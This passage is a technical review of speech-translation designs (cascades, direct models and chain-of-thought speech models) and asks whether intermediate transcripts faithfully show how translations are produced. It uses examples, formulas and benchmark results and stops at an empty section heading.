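# Chain-of-thought speech models and cascaded pipelines: do written intermediate steps show how the output was reached?

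## How cascades, direct models and chain-of-thought speech models differ

Speech translation turns speech in one language into text or speech in another. For most of its history, engineers split the task in two. Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turned the speech into a transcript in the same language, and a second program translated the transcript. Many newer systems are single large language models that take audio as input. Some write out a transcript before they translate or reply.

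Researchers disagree about whether the transcript shows how the model got from the sound to its output. Some value it as a way to inspect a single model. Others hold that only a pipeline of separate parts lets anyone trace an output back to its source, and still others doubt that a written step necessarily explains anything. Much of the disagreement depends on what the step that writes the translation receives as its input.

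### One sentence through three designs

Suppose a speaker says "They sold the ship" and a listener needs it in German. The correct translation is "Sie haben das Schiff verkauft". "Ship" and "sheep" sound alike, so the recognition step might write "They sold the sheep". The German for sheep, "Schaf", takes the same article as "Schiff", so the right and wrong translations differ by only one noun.

A *cascade* runs two models in sequence. The recogniser transcribes the audio, and the second model receives only that transcript and translates it into German. If the transcript contains "sheep", a translator that doesn't correct the transcript must write "Schaf". A good text translator might correct the mistake if earlier sentences mentioned a harbour and a crew, but it would be relying on words in the transcript, so a reader could follow the correction. Usually the mistake carries through to the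 translation, which is called error propagation.

A *direct model* translates audio into German with no written step in between. Weiss, Chorowski and colleagues (2017) built an early direct model for Spanish telephone calls in *Sequence-to-Sequence Models Can Directly Translate Foreign Speech*. An encoder network turned the audio into a series of vectors, and a decoder network wrote English from the vectors. They point out that producing a Spanish transcript from the same vectors takes a separate decoder. In an English-to-German model, such a decoder could print "sheep" next to a translation that has "Schiff" (ship), and neither text would have been used to produce the other.

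A *chain-of-thought (CoT) speech model* is a single model that writes the transcript first and the translation second, with the audio still in its input. Typically, an audio encoder feeds a language model through an adapter, a small network that converts sound features into the form in which the language model takes in words. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) describes this layout. The instruction can be as simple as the one in *Transcribe, Translate, and Optimize* (Dong, Huang and Wang, 2026), "First transcribe the speech in English, then translate it", with each part between its own tags. The model produces its response piece by piece, and every piece can draw on everything before it. When it reaches the German noun, it has both the written word "sheep" and the recording of "ship" available. It may write "Schaf", as the cascade did, or the correct "Schiff",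 which the transcript does not explain.

A fourth arrangement, the *self-cascade*, is useful mainly to experimenters. One model transcribes the speech, then translates its own transcript without the audio. *Listening or Reading?* (Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a CoT run of the same model. Because the network is the same, a difference in how the two runs translate a given transcript suggests that the audio affected the translation. An ordinary cascade is a poorer control because its recogniser and translator may be better or worse than the CoT model at transcription and translation.

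### From pipelines to single models

*Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, a survey by Sperber and Paulik (2020), traces cascades back to the late 1980s. Early ones broke easily because their translation programs relied on parsers that could not handle malformed sentences. Researchers later reduced the problem by passing on several candidate transcripts instead of one. If "ship" were second on such a list, a cascade could still reach "Schiff", and the list would show how. In December 2016 Bérard, Pietquin and colleagues, in *Listen and Translate*, presented a first attempt at an end-to-end system that used no source-language text in training or in use, and Weiss and colleagues followed with their model in 2017. Direct models then faced a shortage of recordings paired with translations. From 2023 developers of speech language models brought back the written transcript, now produced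 inside a single model. In *Revisiting Direct Speech-to-Text Translation with Speech LLMs*, Pareras, Gállego and colleagues (2025) attribute the usual advantage of CoT over direct prompting to data, since each step can learn from the large existing collections for recognition and for text translation.

The written step became popular largely because it improved translation quality, with inspection as a possible extra benefit. Cascades are still in use, however. Papi and colleagues compared six speech language models with sixteen other systems, all built from models under 32 billion parameters. They found cascades the most reliable overall, though the newest speech models matched or beat them in various settings. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) describes a cascade, chosen partly because cascades had done best in the previous year's contest.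 In contrast, *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026) reports that a speech language model, Qwen3-Omni, produced better text quality into English than two cascades and a direct system.

### The designs as probabilities

Sperber and Paulik write the designs in a common notation. Let X be the audio, S a transcript and T the translation. For any system at all,

P(T | X) = Σ_S P(S | X) · P(T | S, X)

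The right-hand side sums over every possible transcript, multiplying the probability of the transcript given the audio by the probability of the translation given both the transcript and the audio. So far, this makes no assumptions. The designs differ in how much of the right-hand side they keep.

- The cascade uses P(S | X) and then P(T | S).
- The CoT model uses P(S | X) and then P(T | X, S).
- The direct model estimates P(T | X) in one go.

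Both the cascade and the CoT model usually use a single transcript, whereas the formula sums over all of them. The cascade also drops X from the second factor, which assumes that T is independent of X given S, so the recording affects the translation only through the transcript. If the recording had a different speaker, an angry voice, or even other words, but the recogniser produced the same transcript, the translation probabilities would not change.

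Sperber and Paulik treat this as a loss of information. In their example, "this is my niece, Lucy", intonation shows whether Lucy is the niece or the person addressed, and the two meanings need different Japanese translations. For someone reading the transcript, though, the same assumption guarantees that whatever the recording contributed to the translation went through the transcribed words.

A CoT model lacks that guarantee because P(T | X, S) also depends on the audio, X. Suppose, for illustration, that a text translator given "They sold the sheep" writes "Schiff" with probability 0.02. For a CoT model with the same transcript, the probability might also be 0.02, if it translates the transcript and ignores the audio. It could instead be 0.9, if the audio outweighs the transcript. The formula allows both values and anything in between, so a reader who sees only the transcript cannot tell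 which kind of model produced the translation.

In 2020 this design was still mostly an idea. Sperber and Paulik called it a "committed triangle" and listed the version with ordinary written transcripts as unexplored. They also observed that it strictly generalises the cascade, so in theory, with proper training, it should never do worse. But this also means that a CoT model can ignore the recording while translating and work as a cascade within a single network, which is a drawback if the aim is for the model to use the audio.

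Training may well lead the model to rely on the transcript more than the audio. Dong and colleagues describe how, in ordinary supervised training, the model practises translating after correct reference transcripts, while in use it must translate after its own. If every training transcript is correct, the audio adds little information about the words, and the model gets little practice in using it to correct transcript errors.

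### Two links and a bypass

A transcript can show how the output was reached only if two links hold. The link from audio to text holds when the transcript is *grounded*, meaning that it depends on the recording and agrees with it. The link from text to output holds when the translation depends on the transcript. Either link can fail without the other. For example, if a system wrongly transcribes a word as "sheep" and then translates "sheep" as "Schaf", only the first link has failed.

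Besides these links, a CoT model has a *bypass*, a route by which the audio can influence the output without passing through the words of the transcript. A cascade has no bypass by design. We can measure how much the bypass affects a CoT model's output by holding S fixed, changing X, and checking whether the probabilities for T change.

The bypass is useful because it is the only way the model can produce "Schiff" when the transcript reads "sheep" and the surrounding words give no hint. It is also the only way tone of voice can affect the translation if the transcript records only words. But the transcript leaves out every decision made this way. A developer who wants the audio to correct the transcript is therefore asking for a less complete written record, and much of the argument over CoT models seems to come from this trade-off.

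For a CoT model, the four possible pairs of nouns tell a reader different amounts:

| Transcript | Translation | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| ship | Schiff | Very little: the noun may come from the transcript, from the audio, or from both |
| sheep | Schaf | Probably a carried-over error, though the same mishearing could have reached the output straight from the audio |
| sheep | Schiff | The transcript does not account for the noun; the audio or a guess from context does |
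| ship | Schaf | Something went wrong after the transcript, in the translation step or through the bypass |

With a good recogniser, the case in the top row is by far the most common, but it can occur even if the model never uses its own transcript. Agreement between transcript and translation is therefore weak evidence that the model produced the translation from the transcript.

### Faithful and plausible text

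In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In their worst case, a judge reads a model's prediction about reoffending alongside a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual basis for the prediction.

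It is easy for a transcript to seem plausible. A listener who hears "ship" in the recording and reads "ship" in the transcript is satisfied. But that checks only the link from audio to text, not what the model did next, so a transcript can be accurate word for word and still be unfaithful as an account of the translation. Jacovi and Goldberg say that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of an explanation's quality or human-made correct answers at all, because both measure what people expect a good explanation to look like.

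They also warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified before anyone relies on it. For a cascade, part of the claim is easy to verify by inspecting what the second model receives. This shows whether anything besides the transcript passes between the two models, but not how each model works internally. The format of a CoT model's response can't verify the claim, because the same tags surround the transcript whether or not the translation depends on it.

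Their last recommendation is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which suits speech translation fairly well. In the run from "They sold the sheep" to "Sie haben das Schiff verkauft", the transcript matches everything in the German except the noun. Calling it simply "unfaithful" would ignore most of the information it provides. But degrees of faithfulness are hard to measure in practice. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests with different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

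A *reasoning trace*, free-form text in which a model reasons towards an answer, is harder to check than a transcript. A transcript can be compared with the words the speaker said, and it makes no claim about why the model chose a translation. A trace might read: "The word could be 'sheep', but the vowel is short, so it is probably 'ship'." If this described what the model did, it would explain the translation "Schiff". But it could equally be an explanation that fits the answer without describing how the model reached it, and no reference text exists to check it against.

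*Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) sorts traces from text translation by whether the reasoning is sound and whether the translation is right. In one category, the "silent translation error", the translation is wrong but the trace shows no detectable problem. Sorting traces this way helps find suspicious cases, but it can't show whether the trace led to the output. A model can write sound reasoning and then a right answer without using the reasoning, just as it can write "ship" and then "Schiff" without using the first word to produce the second. To test for causes, the paper alters the trace and measures how much the model's accuracy changes.

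### How researchers score transcripts and translations

Experiments on these questions mostly report three numbers. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* defines *word error rate* (WER) as the number of inserted, substituted and deleted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, times 100. Writing "sheep" for "ship" is one error in four words, or 25%. Writing "a" for "the" gives the same WER but affects the German translation far less.

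The chapter *Machine Translation* explains *BLEU*, which measures how many of a translation's word sequences, from one to four words long, also occur in a human translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. Researchers compute it over a whole test set on a scale of 0 to 100, so one wrong noun barely changes the score. On one test set, the direct model of Weiss and colleagues scored 47.3 and their cascade scored 45.5.

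*xCOMET*, by Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), is a neural network trained on human quality ratings. It scores each translation from 0 to 1 (usually multiplied by 100) and marks the spans it classifies as errors. A metric like this can give a high score to a good paraphrase that BLEU would penalize.

None of the three scores measures faithfulness, since "Schiff" earns full marks whichever route produced it. The scores become evidence about the route when an experimenter changes one input and keeps the rest fixed. In a simple case of this, Dong and colleagues kept the audio and the prompt, replaced the CoT model's transcript with the correct one, and let the model continue. The model's transcripts had a WER of only 7.17% on CoVoST 2, a standard test set, but correcting them still raised average BLEU over four target languages from 32.60 to 35.15. The gain was about the same, from 33.42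 to 36.19, after further training that rewarded good transcripts and good translations together.

Correct transcripts would not have helped if the model had already been recovering the right words from the audio. The transcript therefore has a real influence on this model's output, and the audio did not correct all of the transcript's mistakes. The experiment cannot show how many it did correct. Measuring that would require deliberately putting wrong words into the transcript, leaving the audio unchanged, and counting how often the model still outputs "Schiff".

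## The case for written steps inside a single model

If users can edit a CoT model's transcript, they can correct a word and have the model translate again. A direct model produces no transcript to edit, and the case for written steps starts from that difference. Supporters need to show only that people can read the transcript, that correcting it changes the translation, and that a single model with a transcript translates at least as well as a pipeline. They don't need to show that the transcript records everything that influenced the translation.

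*Speech Translation with Large Language Models* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) makes this case most openly. The team, at ByteDance, observed that industry still preferred cascades seven years after the idea of direct translation first appeared. Their system, LLM-ST, can write a transcript before it translates. They hoped the system would challenge the attachment to "more controllable" cascades by proving that a single model can also "provide visibility into intermediate outputs".

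### Why the transcript can influence the translation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. For a transcript S with tokens s₁, s₂, … and a translation T with tokens t₁, t₂, …, the probability of the whole response to the audio X is

P(S, T | X) = ∏ᵢ P(sᵢ | X, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) · ∏ⱼ P(tⱼ | X, S, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

The first product covers the transcript, S, and the second covers the translation. S appears in every factor of the second product, just as it would if a user had typed it. If a direct model prints a transcript from a separate decoder, S appears in none of the translation's factors, so editing the transcript would not change the translation.

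Written steps let a user run a small causal experiment without access to the model's internals. In the earlier recording of "They sold the ship", an English speaker with no German can see that the transcript has "sheep". She can change it to "ship" and let the model continue from there. If "Schaf" then becomes "Schiff", the written word made the difference, because the audio and the instruction stayed the same. If "Schaf" remains, something else caused it. Where the model picks words with some randomness, she would have to repeat both runs.

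Even when nobody notices a mistake, the model may still correct it using the audio. *Speech-to-Text Translation with Phoneme-Augmented CoT* (Gállego, Pareras et al., 2025) says the advantage of CoT over a cascade is that access to the audio during translation reduces the accumulation of errors.

But the formula guarantees only that the model *can* use S. Researchers have to measure how much the transcript affects the output and how often the model uses the audio to correct the transcript.

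### How the systems write their steps

*SpeechGPT* (2023) used an early version of the format for spoken dialogue. It prompted the model to transcribe a spoken instruction, think about it and write a text response, and then speak the response.

LLM-ST feeds sound features from the encoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, into a language model with 13 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues trained it to transcribe and translate, both separately and in one response. They also taught it longer chains, such as a raw transcript, then a version with punctuation and capitals, then a translation, and then an explanation of the translation. For long recordings, the model processes about 30 seconds at a time and writes timestamps, so a reader who doubts a line can find that passage in the audio.

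Du, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *CoT-ST*, left the audio encoder and the language model unchanged and trained only the small network between them, in three stages:

1. The model receives audio and writes a transcript.
2. It receives audio together with the correct transcript, and writes out the transcript and a translation.
3. It receives only audio, and writes both.

The second stage trains the model to work from a transcript supplied from outside, as it would have to if a user corrected one. Du and colleagues did not retrain the language model, so its ability to translate came from text. They suspect that this ability largely determines how well such systems translate speech. That would support the case for inspection, since a model that learned to translate from text may well rely on the written transcript.

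In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Speech Translation*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) prompt their model with an instruction, the transcript and the encoded audio. A user can therefore correct the transcript by editing the prompt. However, a separately trained model wrote the transcripts in their experiments, and they note that any recogniser could supply them. The transcript therefore can't show how the translating model interpreted the sound. The system is closer to a cascade whose translator also receives the recording.

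Gállego and colleagues added a step in which the model writes phonemes (individual speech sounds) before the transcript, mainly to help with languages that have few recordings. In their example, the model writes /'ka.zə/, then the transcript "casa", then the translation "house". The software stops the model after each step and adds a fixed line introducing the next, which keeps the model to the format. A developer could also insert corrections at these points, though the team built the stops for reliability.

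### What the written step did for translation

All four teams measured translation quality with BLEU. The first column gives the score for a version that translates without a transcript, the second for one that uses a transcript from a recogniser or the model itself, and the third for one given the correct transcript.

| Source | Languages | No transcript | Recognised transcript | Correct transcript |
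|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | English to Chinese | 34.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | Chinese to English | 28.2 | 34.1 | – |
| Du and colleagues | English to Chinese | 40.72 | 47.76 | 56.50 |
| Hu and colleagues | Average of six directions | 31.1 | 32.6 | 35.3 |
| Gállego and colleagues, no phonemes | Catalan, German and Spanish to English | 24.3 | 29.0 | – |
| Gállego and colleagues, no phonemes | Russian, Swedish and Slovenian to English | 7.4 | 11.9 | – |
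| Gállego and colleagues, no phonemes | Italian, Dutch and Polish to English | 5.3 | 4.8 | – |

A transcript helped in every row except the last, which covers languages for which the model had no speech to train on. For LLM-ST's translations into Chinese, most of the average gain came from one set of informal, noisy videos, where BLEU rose from 32.9 to 39.8; on the other four sets it rose by 1.2 points or less. In the other direction, BLEU on one public test set, CoVoST 2, rose from 17.8 to 37.6, while COMET, a learned quality score related to xCOMET, rose only from 82.7 to 83.7. LLM-ST had trained on data from CoVoST 2, so the instruction to transcribe first may have done more to bring out that dataset's style of wording than to improve the meaning.

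The last column shows the closest test in these papers to correcting the transcript and rerunning the model, applied to a whole test set at once. Correct transcripts added 2.7 points for Hu and colleagues and 8.7 for Du and colleagues. Corrections therefore affect the output, as they did for Dong and colleagues. This is the best evidence in the designers' own results that the translation depends on the written transcript.

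One of Du and colleagues' results complicates this. When they skipped the first training stage, the word error rate of the transcripts rose from 10.89% to 18.92%, but BLEU fell only from 47.76 to 46.52. By contrast, removing the original eleven points of error by giving the model a correct transcript raised BLEU a lot. Perhaps many of the extra errors were harmless, or the model used the audio to compensate for them. The two changes are also not directly comparable, because a model that receives a correct transcript is performing the second-stage task, with a different prompt. Even so, these results give an editor little reason to expect every correction to matter equally.

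The designers' evidence that the audio repairs mistakes is weaker. Huang and colleagues ran LLM-ST as a self-cascade, and it scored 35.6 into Chinese and 22.9 into English, compared with 36.4 and 34.1 for the CoT runs. They attribute the difference to the audio, particularly intonation. But the self-cascade into English also did worse than the same model with no transcript, so something else was probably wrong with it. Its second step used the ordinary text-translation task, which removed the audio but could also have changed the style of the output, because the model had learned that task largely from other data.

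Hu and colleagues compared their model with a cascade that used the same transcripts. The cascade scored 32.8, while their model scored 32.6 in its basic form and 33.5 after they added LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra parameters. With LoRA, the model only tied with the cascade on translation into English, and all of its advantage came from translation out of English. The two systems also had different translation models, so it remains unclear how much the audio contributed. A later, more direct test by Romero-Díaz and colleagues found that a standard CoT model relied mainly on its transcript and made little use of the speech.

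Gállego and colleagues found that their model relied too heavily on its written phonemes, the opposite of ignoring a transcript. They deleted, masked and replaced some of the phonemes in the training data so that the model would have to use the audio too. This helped, but the best translation scores for languages with little or no speech data came from a model that was trained with phonemes and didn't write them in use. For Russian, Swedish and Slovenian, that model averaged 13.9 when it wrote the phonemes and 16.4 when it didn't. The team's explanation is that training with phonemes helps the model learn how sounds relate to text, while writing them out adds a step where errors can spread.

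The argument that cascades produce lower-quality output has not grown stronger since. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, which tested 1,248 combinations of system and language in 2026, found similar translation quality across designs. For medical dialogue, native speakers preferred a cascade of three separate models 70% of the time and the single model Qwen3-Omni 17% of the time. These comparisons cover whole systems, so they can't isolate the effect of a written step. But a buyer who wants readable intermediate text no longer has an obvious reason to expect better accuracy from a single model.

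### A transcript, a written reply and a spoken one

Dialogue gives the written steps more to do, because the model has to decide what to say. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Training for Open E2E Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to produce three things in one sequence. With X for the user's speech, it works as follows:

- It writes a transcript S, using P(S | X).
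- It writes a text reply R, using P(R | X, S).
- It produces the spoken reply Y, using P(Y | X, S, R) and a sample of the voice it should speak in.

Each step resembles a task the base model could already do: recognizing speech, continuing a text, or reading text aloud. Arora and colleagues chose the format for this reason, and the 300 hours of recorded telephone conversations in the Switchboard collection were enough to train the model to use it.

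The evaluation used ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with what the human speaker said next, and perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model (here GPT-2) predicts the text. High perplexity often means incoherent text. On Switchboard, a model that went directly from speech to speech had a ROUGE-1 of 10.5 and a perplexity of 302.2, while the CoT model had 14.2 and 28.5. On Fisher, a larger collection of telephone calls, ROUGE-1 was 11.3 for the direct model and 17.6 for the CoT model. The ROUGE-1 scores look low because people can answer a remark in many ways. A text model of similar size that received the correct transcripts scored only 14.0 on Switchboard.

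The transcripts were poor, with word error rates of 17.6% on Switchboard and 19.5% on Fisher, but replacing them with correct ones barely changed the scores of the replies. Without the usual clean-up of the output, ROUGE-1 stayed at 12.3 on Switchboard and rose from 14.6 to 15.0 on Fisher. Arora and colleagues conclude that reply quality is robust to recognition errors.

This result has several possible explanations. The model may recover the right words from the audio, as the argument for CoT predicts. It may also need only the gist of the transcript, just as a person can respond sensibly to a remark about a trip to the lake after missing a few words. Or the replies may have changed in ways that ROUGE-1 misses. It measures word overlap with one human reply, so two different replies that both share few words with that reply can get similar scores. Checking this would require comparing the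 two sets of replies with each other. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to get a better answer by correcting the transcript. Corrections did help in translation, where nearly every word of the transcript has to reappear in some form.

The written reply has a firmer connection to the output, partly because Arora and colleagues enforced one. Their software generated ten spoken versions of each reply and kept the one whose words best matched the text. They then had Whisper transcribe the speech and compared the transcript with the written reply. On Switchboard, the word error rate was 42.0% without this post-processing and 15.1% with it. Some of these errors were probably Whisper's, since the synthetic speech was often unclear. Without post-processing, then, the model did not reliably say what it had written, but the text made it possible to detect this and choose a better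 version. They couldn't calculate the same figure for the direct model, which has no written reply to compare its speech with. Being able to check speech against a text automatically, without anyone reading it, seems to me the most concrete benefit of an intermediate text in any of these papers.

### What the designers promised

Few of these papers set out to make a model inspectable. Huang and colleagues say in a closing discussion of their work's wider impact that intermediate outputs are visible, a modest claim that the format of the response is enough to support. In reviewing earlier research, Du and colleagues go further and credit chain-of-thought methods in general with "clear, observable reasoning traces" that make a model's decisions transparent and trustworthy. Their experiments measure translation quality, recognition errors and speed, which don't show whether a model is transparent.

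Hu and colleagues promise better translation, Gállego and colleagues better results for languages with little data, and Arora and colleagues more coherent and expressive replies from less training data. None of the three groups claims that the written steps explain the output. Anyone who cites these systems as examples of inspectable speech models is inferring the inspectability from their design.

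The claim can also become stronger when later papers repeat it. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2025) describe a system that listens and speaks at the same time in a follow-up paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Streaming Full-Duplex End-to-End Spoken Dialogue Systems*. They write that earlier work, including their own, had demonstrated "more semantically coherent and interpretable responses", but their earlier paper had measured coherence and not interpretability. They make the same claim for the new system, and their tests again cover things like word overlap, delay, turn-taking and sound quality, not interpretability.

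That system handles the conversation in two-second blocks, and the team tested it with different written steps. With both a transcript and a text reply in each block, ROUGE-1 was 22.3. With only the transcript it was 11.1, lower than the 14.4 of a model that wrote nothing. The version that wrote only the reply scored highest, at 27.9, and the team concluded that the model does not need to write a transcript. Others have kept both steps and looked for ways to shorten the chain. *Efficient Chain-of-Modality Reasoning via Progressive Compression for Spoken Language Models* (2026) adds a reasoning trace between the transcript and the reply, then compresses both the transcript and the trace.

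Dropping the transcript makes sense for designers who judge a written step by its effect on quality and speed. A developer investigating a strange answer from the reply-only version could read the reply the system wrote before speaking, but would have no record of the words it recognised.

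## The case for the cascade as the traceable design

A cascade always leaves a transcript of the words it recognised, because that transcript is the second model's only input. Any recognition error that reaches the translation must therefore also be in the transcript, where anyone who can listen to the recording can find it. This argument does not depend on how either model works internally.

The standard complaint about cascades is that the translator typically has no access to the audio. *Is 42 the Answer to Everything in Subtitling-oriented Speech Translation?* (2020) describes transcription errors as impossible to recover from for this reason, and the speaker's tone of voice is lost too. But the same restriction is how we know that "Schaf" came from the written words.

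### Correcting the transcript and running it again

Because only text passes between the two models, a developer can use a substitution test to find out which one caused a wrong translation. The developer corrects the transcript against the recording, reruns the second model with the same settings, and checks whether the translation is now right.

Suppose a cascade produces 100 wrong translations, and correcting the transcripts fixes 60 of them. Recognition was at fault in those 60, and translation in the other 40. The transcript "They sold the sheep" is one of the 60 if changing "sheep" to "ship" changes the German translation from "Schaf" to "Schiff". A developer who can improve only one part then knows that a perfect recogniser would have prevented 60 of the errors.

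The sum works for a cascade because correcting the transcript removes everything the recogniser did to the translator's input. In a CoT model, correcting the transcript leaves the misleading audio in the input. If the translation stays wrong, the translation step may be poor, or the model may have carried the same mishearing directly from the audio into the output. The 40 would then include both kinds of error, and separating them takes further experiments, such as planting wrong words in the transcript.

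Even in a cascade, the labels need some care. If 15 of the 40 transcripts contained a misheard word but the translator also failed when given the right one, both models need fixing, yet the test counts these cases under translation. A few more of the 40 may depend on intonation, in which case even an excellent translator could fail on the correct words. The 60 also depend partly on the translator, since one better at guessing from context might have corrected some of the mishearings.

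This last complication may be small in practice. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) gave speech-recognition transcripts of questions to several language models of differing ability. Recognition errors reduced the models' performance by a similar proportion, which suggests that the stronger models could not recover much of what was lost in transcription. In Korean, a single wrong character could change the meaning of a question.

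*VākQA* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind on spoken questions in Telugu. Using a recogniser's transcripts instead of correct ones made the results worse for 11.9% of questions and better for 4.8%. In one case the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounded similar, and the model answered "heat". With the correct transcript it answered "fungus". An average over the test set would show only the net change, so a developer looking for causes has to compare the answers one by one.

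*The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) reports that commercial models translated recognisers' transcripts better than human ones in all eight languages tested, despite the recognisers' errors. Open-source cascades did best with human transcripts. The commercial models may have done better with recognisers' transcripts because these often leave out the "ums" and false starts that a careful transcriber writes down. Someone running the substitution test should therefore correct only the misheard words, because replacing the whole transcript with a human one also changes its style, which may be what alters the translation.

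### Swapping one model at a time

Separate models also let a developer look for the source of a weakness that shows up across thousands of sentences. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a benchmark paper on Nigerian languages, paired one recogniser with several translation models to see whether weak results came from recognition or translation.

Papi and colleagues combined four recognisers with three language models as translators. The table shows two of their measurements, the gender gap and the accent gap, for the three recognisers that have both. The gender gap compares how accurately translations handle men and women when the wording makes the gender clear, and a positive number means men fare better. The accent gap is the percentage by which translation quality falls when speakers use a regional variety of Chinese instead of standard Mandarin.

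| Recogniser | Gender gap with Aya | with Gemma3 | with Tower+ | Accent gap with Aya | with Gemma3 | with Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 17.8 | 26.1 | −3.9 | 38.9 | 41.3 | 42.6 |
| Seamless | 19.0 | 26.5 | −3.1 | 32.2 | 34.7 | 32.8 |
| OWSM | 18.9 | 25.2 | −4.2 | 48.3 | 44.0 | 49.2 |

The gender gap barely changes when the recogniser is replaced, but it nearly disappears when Tower+ replaces Gemma3 as the translator. The accent gap depends mostly on the recogniser. A developer could reduce the gender gap by replacing only the translator. The language model inside a single speech model is much harder to replace, because the adapter was trained to produce input for that particular model.

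### What recognition errors cost

Researchers often run the substitution test on a whole test set by scoring the same translator on the speech recogniser's transcripts and then on correct ones. Weiss and colleagues did this in 2017 for Spanish telephone calls. *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation* (2020) reports the same comparison for TED talks, and *When End-to-End is Overkill* (Min, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports it for English speech translated into Chinese.

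| Source | Test set | Word error rate | BLEU, recognised transcripts | BLEU, correct transcripts | Share of BLEU lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Fisher (calls between strangers) | 23.2% | 45.5 | 57.9 | 21% |
| Weiss and colleagues | Callhome (often calls between relatives) | 45.3% | 16.6 | 27.9 | 41% |
| *Tight Integrated End-to-End Training for Cascaded Speech Translation* | TED talks | 10.6% | 27.3 | 31.7 | 14% |
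| Min and colleagues | GigaST | – | 36.8 | 40.2 | 8% |

BLEU scores from different test sets are not comparable, so the last column is safer for comparing results. Where the word error rate is known, the share lost rises with it. The later figures suggest that propagated errors now lower scores much less than they did in 2017, though some of the difference comes from easier recordings.

Weiss and colleagues wrote that their speech systems generally scored about 10 BLEU below the translation of correct transcripts. On Fisher, where translating correct transcripts scored 57.9, their direct model came closer to that score than the cascade did, and it reached 48.7 when it also trained on transcription. But only the cascade's gap of 12.4 points has a clear cause, because the same translator produced both scores and only the transcripts differed. The direct model is a different network from the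 text translator, so its gap could come from misrecognized speech, weaker translation, or both.

A comparison from Google DeepMind shows why the substitution test is needed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *SLM*, joined a speech encoder to a language model and then built a cascade from the same two models. From French to English, the joined model scored 38 BLEU and the cascade 32, a loss they said was "presumably" due to recognition errors. However, the joined model had trained on translations from CoVoST 2, the collection used for the test, and the cascade's language model had not, so some of the six-point gap may reflect that training. Running the language model on correct French transcripts would have separated this effect from recognition errors.

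Each stage of a longer chain can be tested in the same way. In *VākQA*, the average answer score was 3.63 with correct transcripts. It fell to 2.74 when a translation model first translated those transcripts, and full chains of recognition and translation scored between 2.44 and 2.80. Most of the loss seems to have come from translation, even though the recogniser had a word error rate of about 30%.

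### Why the losses occur

Sperber and Paulik trace the losses to three causes, which follow from the ways a cascade simplifies the full sum over transcripts. One is early commitment to a single transcript. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the recogniser gives "They sold the sheep" a probability of 0.55 and "They sold the ship" 0.45. "Sheep" can mean one animal or several, so the translator divides its probability between "das Schaf" (0.5) and "die Schafe" (0.45). Given "ship", it chooses "das Schiff" with probability 0.9. Over both transcripts, the totals are:

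- das Schiff: 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405
- das Schaf: 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275
- die Schafe: 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475

A cascade that passes on only the top transcript can miss the most probable translation. If the recogniser chooses "sheep" and discards "ship", the cascade writes "das Schaf" even when "das Schiff" is the most probable translation of the recording. Summing over every possible transcript would avoid this, but it would take far too much computation. Sperber and Paulik note that the problem disappears when the recogniser makes no errors, so it should matter most on recordings that are hard to hear.

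A cascade can fail even when the recogniser gets every word right, because its two models learned from mismatched data. A recogniser learns from speech and may write no punctuation, while a translator usually learns from edited text. Developers can reduce the mismatch by adapting the translator. In *Coupling Speech Encoders with Downstream Text Models* (2024), researchers gave a translation model extra training on MuST-C, a collection of translated talks. Using recognised transcripts instead of correct ones for this training made no further difference, and they concluded that the cascade's remaining losses came only from errors in the transcripts the translator received in use. Their recogniser had a word error rate of about 10% or less, so the result may not hold for a weaker one.

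*PiDA* (2026), on Vietnamese, still lists training the translator on clean text as one reason recognition errors do so much damage. It found that most of the recogniser's substitutions were systematic confusions between similar sounds. Developers can anticipate such errors and include them in the translator's training data. Their regularity also makes the transcript easier to audit, because a reader who knows the common confusions knows which words to check against the recording.

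The remaining cause is lost information, such as the intonation that shows whether Lucy is the niece or the person addressed. Neither better recognition nor correcting the words can recover it.

### Opaque parts and readable joins

The substitution test identifies the model at fault, but it doesn't explain why that model failed. The recogniser and the translator may each be a network with billions of parameters. In the earlier table, replacing Gemma3 with Tower+ removed the gender gap but didn't show how Gemma3 had produced it.

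*Assessing the Tolerance of Neural Machine Translation Systems Against Speech Recognition Errors* (2019) gives an example from a TED talk in which the recogniser wrote "step back" where the speaker had said "stepped back". Given the faulty transcript, an older kind of translation system made a mistake only at the start of the sentence. In the neural system, the same error affected distant parts of the translation. A reader can see the wrong word in the transcript and can confirm that it caused the change by rerunning the system with "stepped", but neither check shows how one verb ending affected words much later in the sentence.

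Some errors also can't be found by reading the transcript. Anyone who knows that the usual phrase ends in "ledger" will notice the mistake in "Recording the transaction in an immutable distributed lecture", an example from Min and colleagues, but "They sold the sheep" looks fine even if the speaker said something else. Finding that error requires the recording or someone who was there, so a company that deletes its audio and keeps only the transcripts loses much of the benefit of a traceable design.

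### Repairing errors by letting more through

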